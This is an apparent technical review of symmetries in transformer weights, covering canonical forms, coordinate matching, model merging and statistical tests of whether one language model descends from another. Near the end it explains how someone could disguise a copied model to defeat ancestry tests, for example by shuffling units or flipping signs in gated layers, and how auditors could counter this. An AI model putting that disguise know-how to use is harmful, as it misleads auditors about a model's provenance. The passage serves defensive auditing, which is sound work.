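Language models are transformers, which have symmetries besides permutation, scaling and sign flips. An auditor who ignores these extra symmetries can mistake two copies of one model for two different models.

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector of d numbers, which starts as the token's row in an embedding matrix. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its results to it. The running total is called the residual stream. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A normalization step rescales the vector before it enters each part. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

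### The symmetries part by part

Attention consists of several heads working in parallel, each with four matrices, Q, K, V and O. If x is a token's vector, written as a row, the head computes a query xQ, a key xK and a value xV, each with d_k numbers. The dot products of one token's query with the other tokens' keys set the weights in an average of those tokens' values. The matrix O turns that average back into d numbers. Q and K therefore affect the result only through the product QKᵀ, and V and O only through VO. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse into the middle of either product leaves the result unchanged.

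*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a complete language model in this way. The table lists the resulting symmetries, plus the scaling of gated units.

| Part of the model | Change that leaves the output the same |
|---|---|
| Query and key matrices of a head | Q → QA and K → K(A⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible A |
| Value and output matrices of a head | V → VB and O → B⁻¹O, for any invertible B |
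| Heads in a layer | Any reordering |
| Feed-forward units in a layer | Any reordering |
| A gated feed-forward unit | Multiply its "up" weights by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, for any nonzero c |
| A normalization gain | Multiply it by c and divide the weights that read it by c, for any nonzero c |
| Residual stream | x → xG, with W → GᵀW for matrices that read from it and W → WG for matrices that write to it, for any G that normalization permits |

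For example, suppose a query is (1, 2) and a key is (4, 1), so their dot product is 6. Let A have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). The query becomes (4, 2) and the key becomes (2, −1), and their dot product is still 8 − 2 = 6.

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the order of the heads doesn't matter. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that two heads with the same query-key product can also split one value-output product between them in any proportion without changing the layer's output. As with duplicate units, merging the two heads removes this symmetry.

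Gated feed-forward units, common in recent models, have two sets of incoming weights. Each unit applies a nonlinear function to the weighted sum from one set, then multiplies the result by the weighted sum from the other set, the "up" weights. Because no nonlinear function acts on the second sum, multiplying the up weights by any nonzero factor and dividing the outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, notes that the factor can be negative, so flipping the signs of both the up weights and the outgoing weights also preserves the output. Ordinary units with GELU or SiLU activations, smooth relatives of ReLU, have neither the scaling symmetry nor the sign flip.

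Every head has its own A and B, but the whole model shares a single G for the residual stream. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (Van Nierop, 2024) attributes the single G to the skip connections, which add each layer's output to its input and so force all layers to use the same coordinates.

Wolanowsky and colleagues also count reorderings of the vocabulary as symmetries. These change which number stands for which token, so they preserve the model's behaviour only if the tokenizer changes too. If the tokenizer is fixed, the rows of the embedding matrix have known labels, just as the inputs of an image classifier do.

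### Rotary encoding and grouped-query attention

Many language models use rotary position encoding to include word order in attention. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The rotation sits between Q and Kᵀ, so A cancels only if it commutes with the rotation, and most matrices do not. In the example, a quarter turn takes the original key (4, 1) to (−1, 4), and its dot product with the original query is 7. The same turn takes the changed key (2, −1) to (1, 2), and its dot product with the changed query is 8.

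Under rotary encoding, the query and key can still rotate by the same angle within each pair of coordinates, and one can still grow while the other shrinks by the same factor (Bento, 2026, *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*). These changes have d_k free parameters per head, down from d_k² without rotary encoding. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that these changes, together with B and the order of the heads, are the only symmetries of rotary attention, under conditions that exclude degenerate weights. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* proves that the larger set in the table includes every symmetry of attention without rotary encoding.

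Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share a key matrix and a value matrix. Heads that share these matrices must also share A and B. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) works out how this restriction combines with the one from rotary encoding. In a layer with 32 query heads, 8 key heads and 128 coordinates per head, the query-key freedom falls from 524,288 dimensions to 1,024. The value-output side keeps a full invertible matrix for each of the 8 value heads, because rotary encoding does not act on values. Query heads can swap places within their group, and whole groups can also swap places.

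Van Nierop counts 1.47 million redundant dimensions in GPT-2, or 1.3% of its weights, and 201 million in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. The LLaMA figure is too high because it ignores the model's rotary encoding. Correcting for this gives about 118 million, or 0.2% of the weights. These shares are small, but moving along the redundant dimensions can change every weight in every V and O matrix.

Engineers sometimes make such changes for practical reasons. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates the value-output matrices so that storing them at low precision loses less accuracy. It leaves the query-key matrices unchanged because rotary encoding permits too few changes to be worth exploiting. An auditor can therefore come across a transformed file that nobody meant to disguise.

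According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), multiplying one matrix of a pair by c and dividing the other by c remains an exact symmetry even with rotary encoding, grouped queries and gated units, but no standard optimizer preserves it. Two files with identical outputs may therefore produce different outputs after the same further training.

### Which coordinate changes normalization permits

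GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates and multiplies by learned gains, without subtracting the mean.

With both gains equal to 1, LayerNorm maps the vector (1, 3) to (−1, 1). Flipping the sign of the second coordinate gives (1, −3), which LayerNorm maps to (1, −1). If the flip were a symmetry, the output would be (−1, −1), with only the second coordinate's sign changed. The flip is not a symmetry of LayerNorm because it changes the mean. RMSNorm maps (1, 3) to (0.45, 1.34) and (1, −3) to (0.45, −1.34), so the flip changes only the sign of the second output coordinate.

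Sweeney proves the general result for changes that only reorder, flip, rotate or reflect the coordinates. LayerNorm permits any permutation, as well as flipping every coordinate's sign at once, which also negates the offsets. RMSNorm permits every signed permutation, with the gains reordered to match, and nothing else if the gains distinguish the coordinates. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, the independent signs multiply the number of equivalent files by 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

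The gains rule out other rotations. A rotation preserves the vector's length, so rotating before or after dividing by the root mean square gives the same result. Suppose, though, that two coordinates have gains of 1 and 2. After a 45-degree rotation, applying the gains means multiplying by a matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). A list of gains can store only the diagonal entries of a matrix, so it can't represent the two 0.5s.

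Two coordinates can mix only if their gains agree in every normalization step of the model. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five public models and found none, although some single steps had up to 345 coordinates with tied gains.

### Folding the gains into the weights

This theorem treats the stored gains as fixed, but we can multiply each gain into the weights applied to its coordinate and then set the gain to 1. Once every gain is 1, all rotations and reflections of the residual stream become symmetries. The same is possible with LayerNorm. Theus and colleagues rewrite it as RMSNorm applied to a vector with its mean removed, and move the mean subtraction into the preceding matrices. If a model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, multiplying the last gains into the unembedding requires storing the two matrices separately.

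Folding the gains makes single coordinates lose their identity. A signed permutation turns coordinate 17 into plus or minus a single coordinate, while a general rotation spreads it over all of them. Sweeney proves that signed permutations are the only rotations or reflections under which every edit to k coordinates remains an edit to k coordinates. If an auditor wants to say that a behaviour depends on ten particular coordinates, the gains should stay unfolded.

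A test that keeps the gains can miss that two files are equivalent. Someone can fold the gains, rotate the residual stream, choose new gains at random and divide the weights by them. The resulting file has ordinary-looking gains and computes the same function, but no signed permutation connects it to the original. Even without a rotation, moving a factor of 2 from a gain to the weights that follow it produces an equivalent file that no signed permutation can match to the original. The compression methods SliceGPT and QuaRot also fold gains and rotate the coordinates, though not to hide anything.

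### A procedure for the whole model

The following steps produce a canonical form for a transformer.

1. Fold the gains into the weights that read them, or record that they have stayed in place.
2. Replace each head's query-key and value-output pairs by their products, or by standard factors of those products.
3. Fix the scale of gated units, then order the heads and units by quantities that don't depend on the residual stream's coordinates, such as the lengths of their products or weight vectors.
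4. Fix the coordinates of the residual stream, using the embedding matrix or a reference model.
5. Fix the remaining signs, which comes last because sign rules look at individual entries.

We get the standard factors from a singular value decomposition of QKᵀ, which is a sum of at most d_k terms, each a positive number s times a column vector l times a row vector rᵀ. The vectors l have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the vectors r. We list the terms from the largest s to the smallest, and use √s·l as a column of the new Q and √s·r as the matching column of the new K. The new matrices have the same product as the old ones, whatever A someone applied. The vectors l and r can still flip sign together, so step 5 makes the entry of l with the largest magnitude positive.

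To include biases, we can append a constant 1 to the input and treat each bias as an extra row of its matrix, as *Beyond Components* (2025) does to study the roles of individual singular directions. If several heads share a value matrix, the decomposition must use all their output matrices side by side.

This form is undefined when singular values are equal. The two-by-two identity matrix has two singular values of 1, and any pair of perpendicular directions gives a valid decomposition. When singular values are nearly equal, the form is unstable. The matrix with rows (1.001, 0) and (0, 0.999) has singular vectors along the axes, but changing each entry by 0.001 can turn it into the matrix with rows (1, 0.001) and (0.001, 1), whose singular vectors lie at 45 degrees to the axes.

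The products have neither problem, because they change smoothly with the weights. This makes them better for measuring how far apart two heads are. Wolanowsky and colleagues show that the products lose only the symmetry if each head's matrices have full rank, meaning that none of their columns is redundant. However, a product can be much larger than the two matrices it replaces. If d is 4,096 and d_k is 128, it has 16.8 million entries, while the two matrices have about 1 million. An entry of a product also doesn't correspond to any single stored weight, so an auditor who wants to know which weights someone edited needs the factors.

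François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, prefer invariants to canonical forms. They argue that choosing a canonical form introduces preferred directions that may obscure the structure a model has learned, and they propose building attention from invariant products instead. They report no experiments.

Rotary encoding changes step 2 because equal query-key products no longer prove that two heads are equivalent. In the earlier example, the two versions of the head have the same QKᵀ but give scores of 7 and 8 after a quarter turn. We must treat each pair of coordinates separately. Let Q₂ and K₂ be the two columns of Q and K for one pair, and let J be the quarter-turn matrix. The products Q₂K₂ᵀ and Q₂JK₂ᵀ determine the pair's contribution at every distance. To get a file instead of an invariant, we make Q₂ and K₂ equally long and turn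 both until the longest row of Q₂ points along the positive first axis. The pairs need no sorting, since each one turns at its own speed.

Invariants can also give clues about a head's function. Bento measured how much each head's query-key product changes with the distance between tokens, relative to its size at distance zero. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion weights, induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, tended to have low values. The rank correlations were between −0.55 and −0.74, and each model's ten strongest induction heads were among the lowest 7 to 30% of all heads. This measure can narrow the search for induction heads without anyone running the model, but a low value alone doesn't identify one.

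Step 4 can use the vocabulary, because the tokens have a known order. Each residual coordinate has its own column in the embedding matrix, with one entry per token. If the gains are still in place, we can sort the columns by length and, for RMSNorm, make the largest entry in each one positive. If we have folded the gains, we can rotate the residual stream until the columns are perpendicular, which again takes a singular value decomposition. Both rules run into near-ties when there are thousands of columns, so aligning to a reference model is again the better choice for successive versions of one model.

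### Matching coordinates that may have changed sign

To align two residual streams, we can run both models on the same text, record every coordinate and solve an assignment problem on the correlations. With RMSNorm, this fails if the matching ignores sign flips. Suppose coordinate 17 of one model is the negative of coordinate 203 of the other. Their correlation is −1, the lowest possible score, so a method that maximizes total correlation will avoid pairing them, even though they are the correct match.

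Sweeney's solution, sign-marginalized matching, uses a single assignment problem on the absolute values of the correlations, then gives each matched pair the sign of its correlation. This finds the best signed permutation because that sign is the best choice for any given pair. Sweeney also proves that if the coordinates are uncorrelated and half the signs are negative, the ordinary method recovers only about half of the pairs, however much text it uses.

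To check this, Sweeney applied a known random signed permutation to three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and tried to recover it from about 500 tokens of text.

| Model | Pairs recovered without signs | Pairs recovered with signs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 49.5% | 100% |

Solving the assignment problem took a few seconds for 4,096 coordinates. A faster greedy method recovered 94.7% of the pairs.

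A second control tested whether the signs matter in practice. Sweeney trained an adapter (a small set of weight changes that adds a skill to a model) for Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Sweeney then relabelled the base model with a known signed permutation and transferred the adapter to the relabelled model in several ways.

| Treatment of the adapter | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy, TinyLlama-1.1B |
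|---|---|---|
| Original model with adapter | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Relabelled model without adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Adapter copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Adapter permuted, signs ignored | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Adapter permuted with signs | 0.944 | 0.950 |

On Qwen, applying the correct permutation but ignoring the signs was no better than leaving the adapter out. Ignoring the signs reverses about half of the adapter's columns, and each reversed column is off by twice its length, so the expected squared error is twice the adapter's squared length.

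Both controls had an exact answer because Sweeney planted one. Fine-tuned models mostly keep their parent's coordinates and signs, so they seldom need matching, while separately pretrained models share only a small fraction of matchable coordinates. The method still returned about 50% negative signs when Sweeney shuffled the text so that the two models' records no longer corresponded, so the fitted signs are not evidence of a relationship between the models.

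### Joining separately trained transformers

Allowing sign flips also helps merge models that no exact symmetry connects. Sweeney trained two RMSNorm models with about 10 million weights each on the same text from different random seeds. The loss barrier between them was 1.68 without alignment, 0.66 after matching by permutation and 0.42 after matching by signed permutation.

Theus and colleagues go further by allowing any rotation or reflection of the residual stream. Their weight-matching method pairs heads by solving an assignment problem on the distances between the heads' query-key and value-output products, and pairs feed-forward units much as Git Re-Basin does. It then finds the rotation that brings the two models' residual-stream weights closest together. This is the Procrustes problem, which one singular value decomposition solves exactly. The method repeats these steps because each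 depends on the others.

Learned matching starts from that result and adjusts the pairings and the rotation to lower the merged model's loss on training data. Every adjustment is a symmetry, so it doesn't change the second model's outputs.

They tested both methods on small vision transformers, which classify images, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. These had six layers, eight heads per layer and 256 residual coordinates. They also trained two GPT-2-style language models, each with six layers and 512 residual coordinates, on BookCorpus, a collection of books. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

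| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Theus and colleagues were the first to reach a barrier of zero between separately trained vision transformers. The barrier between language models was still 0.41, which means that the merged model assigns the correct next token, on geometric average, about two-thirds of the probability that the originals do.

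Rotations matter, since restricting the residual stream to permutations left a substantial barrier in all three tests. It is less clear what we can infer from the zero barriers about which heads or units correspond, because learned matching searches for whatever makes the merged model work. For an auditor, the more useful finding is that learned matching left weight matching's pairings of heads and units essentially unchanged and made only small corrections to the rotation. The pairings therefore came from the weights alone. Theus and colleagues had no larger language models to test. Their models also did not use rotary encoding, so applying the method to a current model would mean replacing the query-key product used to compare heads.

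A model can be converted to use a wider residual stream without changing its outputs. Two model files with different widths can therefore represent the same function, and a canonical form that assumes a fixed width would not detect that they are equivalent.

### Testing a canonicalizer with a planted relabelling

A planted relabelling can test a program that computes canonical forms. The tester applies a random symmetry to a copy of a model, runs the original and the copy on the same inputs, and then computes the canonical form of each. Both the logits and the canonical forms should match to within rounding error.

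If the logits disagree, the planted change was not a symmetry, and comparing the forms is meaningless. Sweeney ran this first check on seven models in 32-bit arithmetic, using signed permutations for those with RMSNorm and plain permutations for those with LayerNorm. The largest logit difference for each model was between 0.000004 and 0.00013. A signed permutation only moves and negates stored numbers, so these differences come from adding the same numbers in a different order.

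Two deliberate mistakes changed the output far more than correct transformations did. Independent sign flips in GPT-2, which LayerNorm does not permit, changed a logit by 105.8. In a copy of TinyLlama with added biases, relabelling the weights but not the biases changed a logit by 10.1. The gap is wide enough that the tester doesn't need to choose the threshold carefully.

If the logits agree but the forms differ, the program has missed a symmetry or hit a tie. Applying each kind of symmetry separately shows which step is at fault, and repeating the test with several random seeds helps expose rare ties. The tester should also change a few weights in a way that alters the outputs and confirm that the form changes, because otherwise a program that returned the same file for every model would pass.

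Invertible matrices need more care than permutations. If A stretches some directions a thousand times more than others, rounding errors can grow by a similar factor, so the planted matrices should be close to rotations. The tester should also apply the change and compute the forms in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, because bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for language models, can round a weight by up to 0.4%.

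The same control can test published claims about particular coordinates. Sweeney relabelled four language models and listed the ten coordinates that contributed most to an output. None of the ten original numbers appeared in the new lists, but reversing the known relabelling recovered all ten. A program that assigns stable names should recover them without being given the relabelling.

Passing the test shows only that the program removes the symmetries the tester applied. If an audit has to withstand deliberate disguise, the test should include a copy of the network with its gains folded in, its residual stream rotated and new random gains added. A program that handles only signed permutations will fail on that copy.

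## Comparing training runs and testing shared ancestry

An auditor may compare independently trained networks to measure how closely their matched parts agree, for example to judge whether a finding about one model's units will hold for another's. An auditor may also test whether a model that its publisher describes as new started from someone else's weights. Even a faint resemblance can settle that question if independent training could not have produced it.

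Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, call two models independent if their training started from separately drawn random weights. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds are therefore independent. A distilled model that started from fresh random weights is also independent of the model whose outputs it learned to imitate. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a Cisco study of models from NVIDIA and Alibaba, lists other things that one model can take from another, such as synthetic training data and reward signals. The tests below look for inherited weights, so they would miss these.

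### Matching coordinates between separate pretraining runs

Sweeney ran pairs of separately pretrained language models on the same text and fitted maps from one model's residual-stream coordinates to the other's. Text that played no part in the fitting then served as the test. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing each coordinate's average, and negative for anything worse than that. These are the results for Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, fitted on 70,656 rows of activations:

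| Map | R² on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Same coordinate numbers | −0.971 |
| Permutation | −0.742 |
| Signed permutation | −0.722 |
| Rotation or reflection | 0.146 |
| Ridge regression | 0.467 |

The first three maps predict each coordinate from a single coordinate of the other model. If the two coordinates have the same variance and a correlation of r, then R² is 2r − 1. Unrelated coordinates score −1, and a score of −0.722 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. Shrinking the predictions could raise R² only to r², or about 0.02.

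Ridge regression predicts each coordinate from a weighted sum of all of the other model's coordinates, with a penalty on large weights. It explained almost half the variance, so the two models represent much of the same information. But information in a single coordinate of one model is spread over many coordinates in the other, and no reordering or sign flip can undo that. A rotation can mix coordinates, and it becomes a symmetry once the normalization gains are folded into the weights. Even the best rotation left most of the variance unexplained, which suggests that these two models differ by more than their choice of coordinates.

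Some individual coordinates might still correspond. To find them, Sweeney repeated the matching on encyclopedia articles, school mathematics problems and short programming tasks, and kept a coordinate only if it matched the same partner with the same sign each time. If the three matchings were random and independent, the chance of keeping any of the 896 coordinates would be about 1 in 3,600.

| Models | Stable coordinates | Share | Stable, with opposite signs |
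|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28 of 896 | 3.1% | 10 |
| Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 of 1,536 | 1.0% | 6 |
| TinyLlama, two pretraining runs | 10 of 2,048 | 0.5% | 3 |

Sweeney then checked whether the opposite signs were real by raising a coordinate by eight standard deviations in one model, changing its partner in the other, and measuring the correlation between the resulting changes in the two models' logits.

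| Models | Partner moved with fitted sign | Partner moved with sign ignored | Random coordinate moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5B | 0.185 | −0.010 | 0.022 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 0.189 | −0.021 | −0.011 |
| TinyLlama | 0.169 | −0.051 | 0.002 |

The fitted sign gave the higher correlation for all 19 oppositely signed pairs. Sweeney also checked the 0.5B models by fitting a rotation and keeping only its largest entry for each stable coordinate. These entries gave the same partner and sign for all ten oppositely signed pairs.

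These correspondences are real but weak. Even the most reliably matched coordinates in the model have only loosely similar effects (a correlation of 0.19). An auditor who finds something in coordinate 17 of one pretraining run therefore has almost no basis for looking for it in any particular coordinate of another.

### What the remaining loss barrier means

The loss barrier gives a second measure of how much alignment can explain. Some barrier remained between Sweeney's two 10-million-weight models after matching by signed permutation. These models had four layers and 256 residual coordinates, and were trained for 1,000 steps.

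Planted relabellings test the case where a symmetry is the main difference between two files. In the Llama-2 test, Sweeney relabelled a copy of the model and then trained it on code for 50 steps.

| Models | No alignment | Permutation, signs ignored | Signed permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama and a relabelled copy | 6.36 | 6.47 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B and a relabelled, briefly trained copy | 6.14 | 7.69 | 0.00 |
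| Two 10-million-weight models, different seeds | 1.68 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

In the first two rows, the correct permutation without its signs raised the barrier, because averaging a weight with its negative gives zero. The correct signed permutation removed the barrier.

The 0.42 left between the independent models is only an upper limit on the part of the difference that no symmetry explains. The matching may have missed a better signed permutation, and Theus and colleagues found that rotations of the residual stream can remove much more of a barrier than permutations do. The R² results are better evidence of real differences between runs because they include a rotation.

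### Why outputs alone can't supply a map

Sweeney proves that no method can work out a coordinate map from a model's outputs alone. This matters because many models are available only through an interface that returns outputs and hides the weights.

A rule that uses only the functions two networks compute cannot find the symmetry that aligns the second network with the first, unless the networks have no symmetries. Relabelling the second network's units doesn't change its function, so the rule returns the same answer as before, but the correct answer changes because the units have moved.

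In the first example file for f(x, y) = 2·relu(3x + 4y) + 5·relu(x), unit 1 responds to 3x + 4y, and in the second, it responds to x. The two files give identical outputs for every input, so we can't tell from the outputs which position holds which unit. A map between their units has to come from weights, activations or a known common starting point.

### Why similar activations are weak evidence

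A hidden layer's activations depend on the order of its units, but researchers often compare activations between networks without matching units. For each network, they compute how similar the layer's activations are for every pair of inputs, then compare the resulting tables. Reordering the units doesn't change a table, but rescaling them does.

In the example's first file, the activations are (3, 1) for the input (1, 0) and (4, 0) for the input (0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0.95. Multiplying the x unit's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 leaves the function unchanged, but the activations become (3, 100) and (4, 0), and their similarity drops to 0.03.

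Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study this effect in networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They show that two networks with exactly the same function can have almost uncorrelated similarity tables, and that networks with different functions can have highly correlated ones. Rescaling, duplicate units and units with no outgoing weight all affect the table. They also give conditions under which choosing the weights with the smallest norm makes the table unique. This choice resembles the canonical form with equal incoming and outgoing lengths, so computing that form before comparing activations would make the comparison more reliable.

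Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found two problems with CKA, a popular score between 0 and 1 based on these tables. One is a statistical bias that gave two sets of unrelated random numbers a score of 0.976 with 200 inputs and 8,192 coordinates. A corrected formula lowered this to 0.001.

The correction does not solve the other problem, since seven pretrained models with no common ancestry still had corrected scores between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so training had made the models more alike. This fits with the success of ridge regression in Sweeney's test, since independent models seem to learn similar information and store it in different coordinates. Similar activations are therefore not enough to show shared ancestry.

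### An exact test from shuffled copies

Zhu and colleagues use permutation symmetry to test whether two models share ancestry. The initial weights of all units in a layer come from the same random distribution, so every order of the units is equally likely. Shuffling the units before ordinary training would produce the same trained network, with its units shuffled in the same way. Every ordering of the trained units is therefore as likely as the one in the file, and an independent second model is no more likely to resemble the network in that order than in any other.

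The test has three steps:

1. Measure the similarity of the two files, for instance by the distance between their weights.
2. Shuffle the units of the first model at random and measure again, repeating this T times.
3. Rank the original similarity among all T + 1 values, breaking ties at random. The p-value is its rank, counting from the most similar, divided by T + 1.

For independent models, the original order of units is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled orders. With 99 shuffles, it has exactly a 1% chance of ranking first, whatever the similarity measure or training data. Fine-tuning mostly leaves units in their inherited positions, so for a parent and its descendant the original order should score higher than every shuffled one.

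If the first model's training treated its units alike, an independently trained second model will get a p-value below 0.01 no more than 1% of the time. A learning rate that depended on a unit's position would break this guarantee. The guarantee holds however the second model was trained, so a developer can test a suspect model without trusting its publisher. A dishonest publisher can make the test miss a real descendant by shuffling its units, but the 1% limit on false positives still holds.

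A p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also give a faster version. It matches the two models' feed-forward units by the cosine similarity of their "up" weights, using a single assignment problem per layer, and then checks whether units tend to get partners with similar numbers. For a layer of h units, where π(i) is the partner of unit i, the measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

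r = 1 − 6·Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

If every unit matches the unit with its own number, r is 1. For independent models, the matching is a random ordering, so r is close to zero. A 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model has 11,008 units per layer, which gives r a standard deviation of about 0.01, so an r of 0.05 in one layer would have a p-value below one in a million. Since each layer could be shuffled separately, the layers' p-values are independent and a standard formula combines them.

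The main experiment used 21 public models with the architecture of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, from six separately trained families. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 share ancestry, and all 69 had extremely small p-values. For descendants of Llama 2, the faster test gave p-values of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, at the limit of what a standard 64-bit number can store. Comparing Llama 2 with independent models gave unremarkable p-values, such as 0.60 for the original LLaMA and 0.36 for Amber. The test worked even for Llemma, which was further trained on 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on.

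The models' outputs were less reliable evidence of shared ancestry. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the original LLaMA's or Amber's did.

Zhu and colleagues also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, against the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. The p-value was again at the limit of about 10⁻³⁰⁸, so the two models are not independent. The same test gave p-values of 0.57 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.54 for Palmyra-Fin-70B. A tiny p-value doesn't show which model came first, because two descendants of a common parent would also produce one.

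### When someone has shuffled the units

The exact test cannot detect a descendant whose units have been shuffled, so Zhu and colleagues designed a robust version that aligns the models first. The robust test uses the two sets of incoming weights in gated feed-forward units, the gate weights and the up weights. They conjecture that any reordering that preserves the output must move a unit's gate and up weights together.

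The robust test runs both models on the same text and matches their units twice, once by the outputs of the gate weights and once by the outputs of the up weights. It then checks whether the two matchings agree. Suppose model B is a copy of A that lists A's units in the order 3, 1, 2. Both matchings will pair A's units 1, 2 and 3 with B's units 2, 3 and 1. In unrelated models, nothing obvious would make the two matchings agree.

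This version's p-values have not been proven valid, so the evidence for their reliability comes from controls. For the 141 independent pairs, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be. For all the related pairs, they were at most about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-weight OLMo models on the same data with different seeds, which is a harder control because the models differ only by chance. The robust test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. Zhu and colleagues interpret these as a broad spread with no false positives. But the values fall at every step, and we can't tell from a single pair of runs whether this is chance or the start of a trend. Four independent p-values would include one this low by chance about 10% of the time. The even spread of p-values across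 public models is reassuring, but those models mostly had different training data. Anyone who plans to use the test on two runs of the same recipe should repeat this control with longer training.

The robust test also works on parts of models. Zhu and colleagues tested every layer of Llama 3.1-8B against every layer of the smaller Llama 3.2 models to identify which Llama 3.1-8B layers the developers had used to initialize each Llama 3.2 layer.

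To imitate a determined adversary, researchers took Vicuna-7B, a descendant of Llama 2, and replaced its feed-forward layers one at a time. Each replacement had twice as many units, started from random weights and was trained to reproduce the old layer's outputs. The test still gave very small values. This is less surprising given identifiability theorems, which show that a layer's function often determines its units up to symmetry. A layer that learns the same function may therefore end up with similar units.

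A simpler disguise may be more effective. Flipping the signs of a gated layer's up weights and outgoing weights leaves the layer's function unchanged but reverses the sign of every up output. The published algorithm matches units by signed cosine similarity, so each unit's true partner would get the lowest possible score. Doing this in every layer should defeat the test. Matching by the absolute value of the similarity, as Sweeney does for residual coordinates, would prevent this.

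### A lineage score that needs no matching of units

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compare networks using an invariant, so they don't need to align the units. For each feed-forward layer, they ignore the activation function and multiply the outgoing weights by the incoming weights to get M = W₂W₁. Reordering or rescaling the units changes W₁ and W₂ but not M.

To see this, give the running example a second output equal to relu(x). The two equivalent files then give the same product:

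| | Incoming weights, W₁ | Outgoing weights, W₂ | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| First file | rows (3, 4) and (1, 0) | rows (2, 5) and (0, 1) | rows (11, 8) and (1, 0) |
| Second file | rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | rows (5, 10) and (1, 0) | rows (11, 8) and (1, 0) |

In trained models with skip connections, M tends to contain a multiple of the identity matrix. This happens in unrelated models too, so Thakur and Khoury subtract it. In the example, the diagonal entries average 5.5, and subtracting 5.5 from each leaves the rows (5.5, 8) and (1, −5.5). Thakur and Khoury then match the two models' layers by the cosine similarity of what remains, and the lineage score is the average similarity of the matched layers.

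The decision rule compares this score with those of independently trained models, and labels the suspect "related" if it resembles the reference model more than any of them does.

For Llama-2-7B, two lightly modified descendants scored 0.995 and 0.996. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models scored at most 0.0004. In small GPT-2-style models, descendants with 70% of their weights removed scored at least 0.855, while distilled students scored about 0.002.

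Thakur and Khoury then shuffled the feed-forward units of four public descendants, as someone might do to hide a copied model:

| Base model of the descendant | Loss of cosine similarity between raw weights | Change in lineage score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.993 | less than 0.0000001 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.949 | less than 0.0000001 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.934 | less than 0.0000001 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.948 | less than 0.0000001 |

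Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the shuffled descendants had a raw similarity of at most 0.066. Two pairs of unrelated models scored higher, with 0.089 for Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA and 0.158 for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Someone comparing raw weights would therefore have judged the descendants to be less related than unrelated models.

Aligning the units first, using Git Re-Basin and a correction for scale, also separated related from unrelated models perfectly. On the small GPT-2-style models, this took 388 milliseconds per pair, compared with 5 for the lineage score. That 76-fold difference hardly matters for one comparison but would matter when searching a large public collection.

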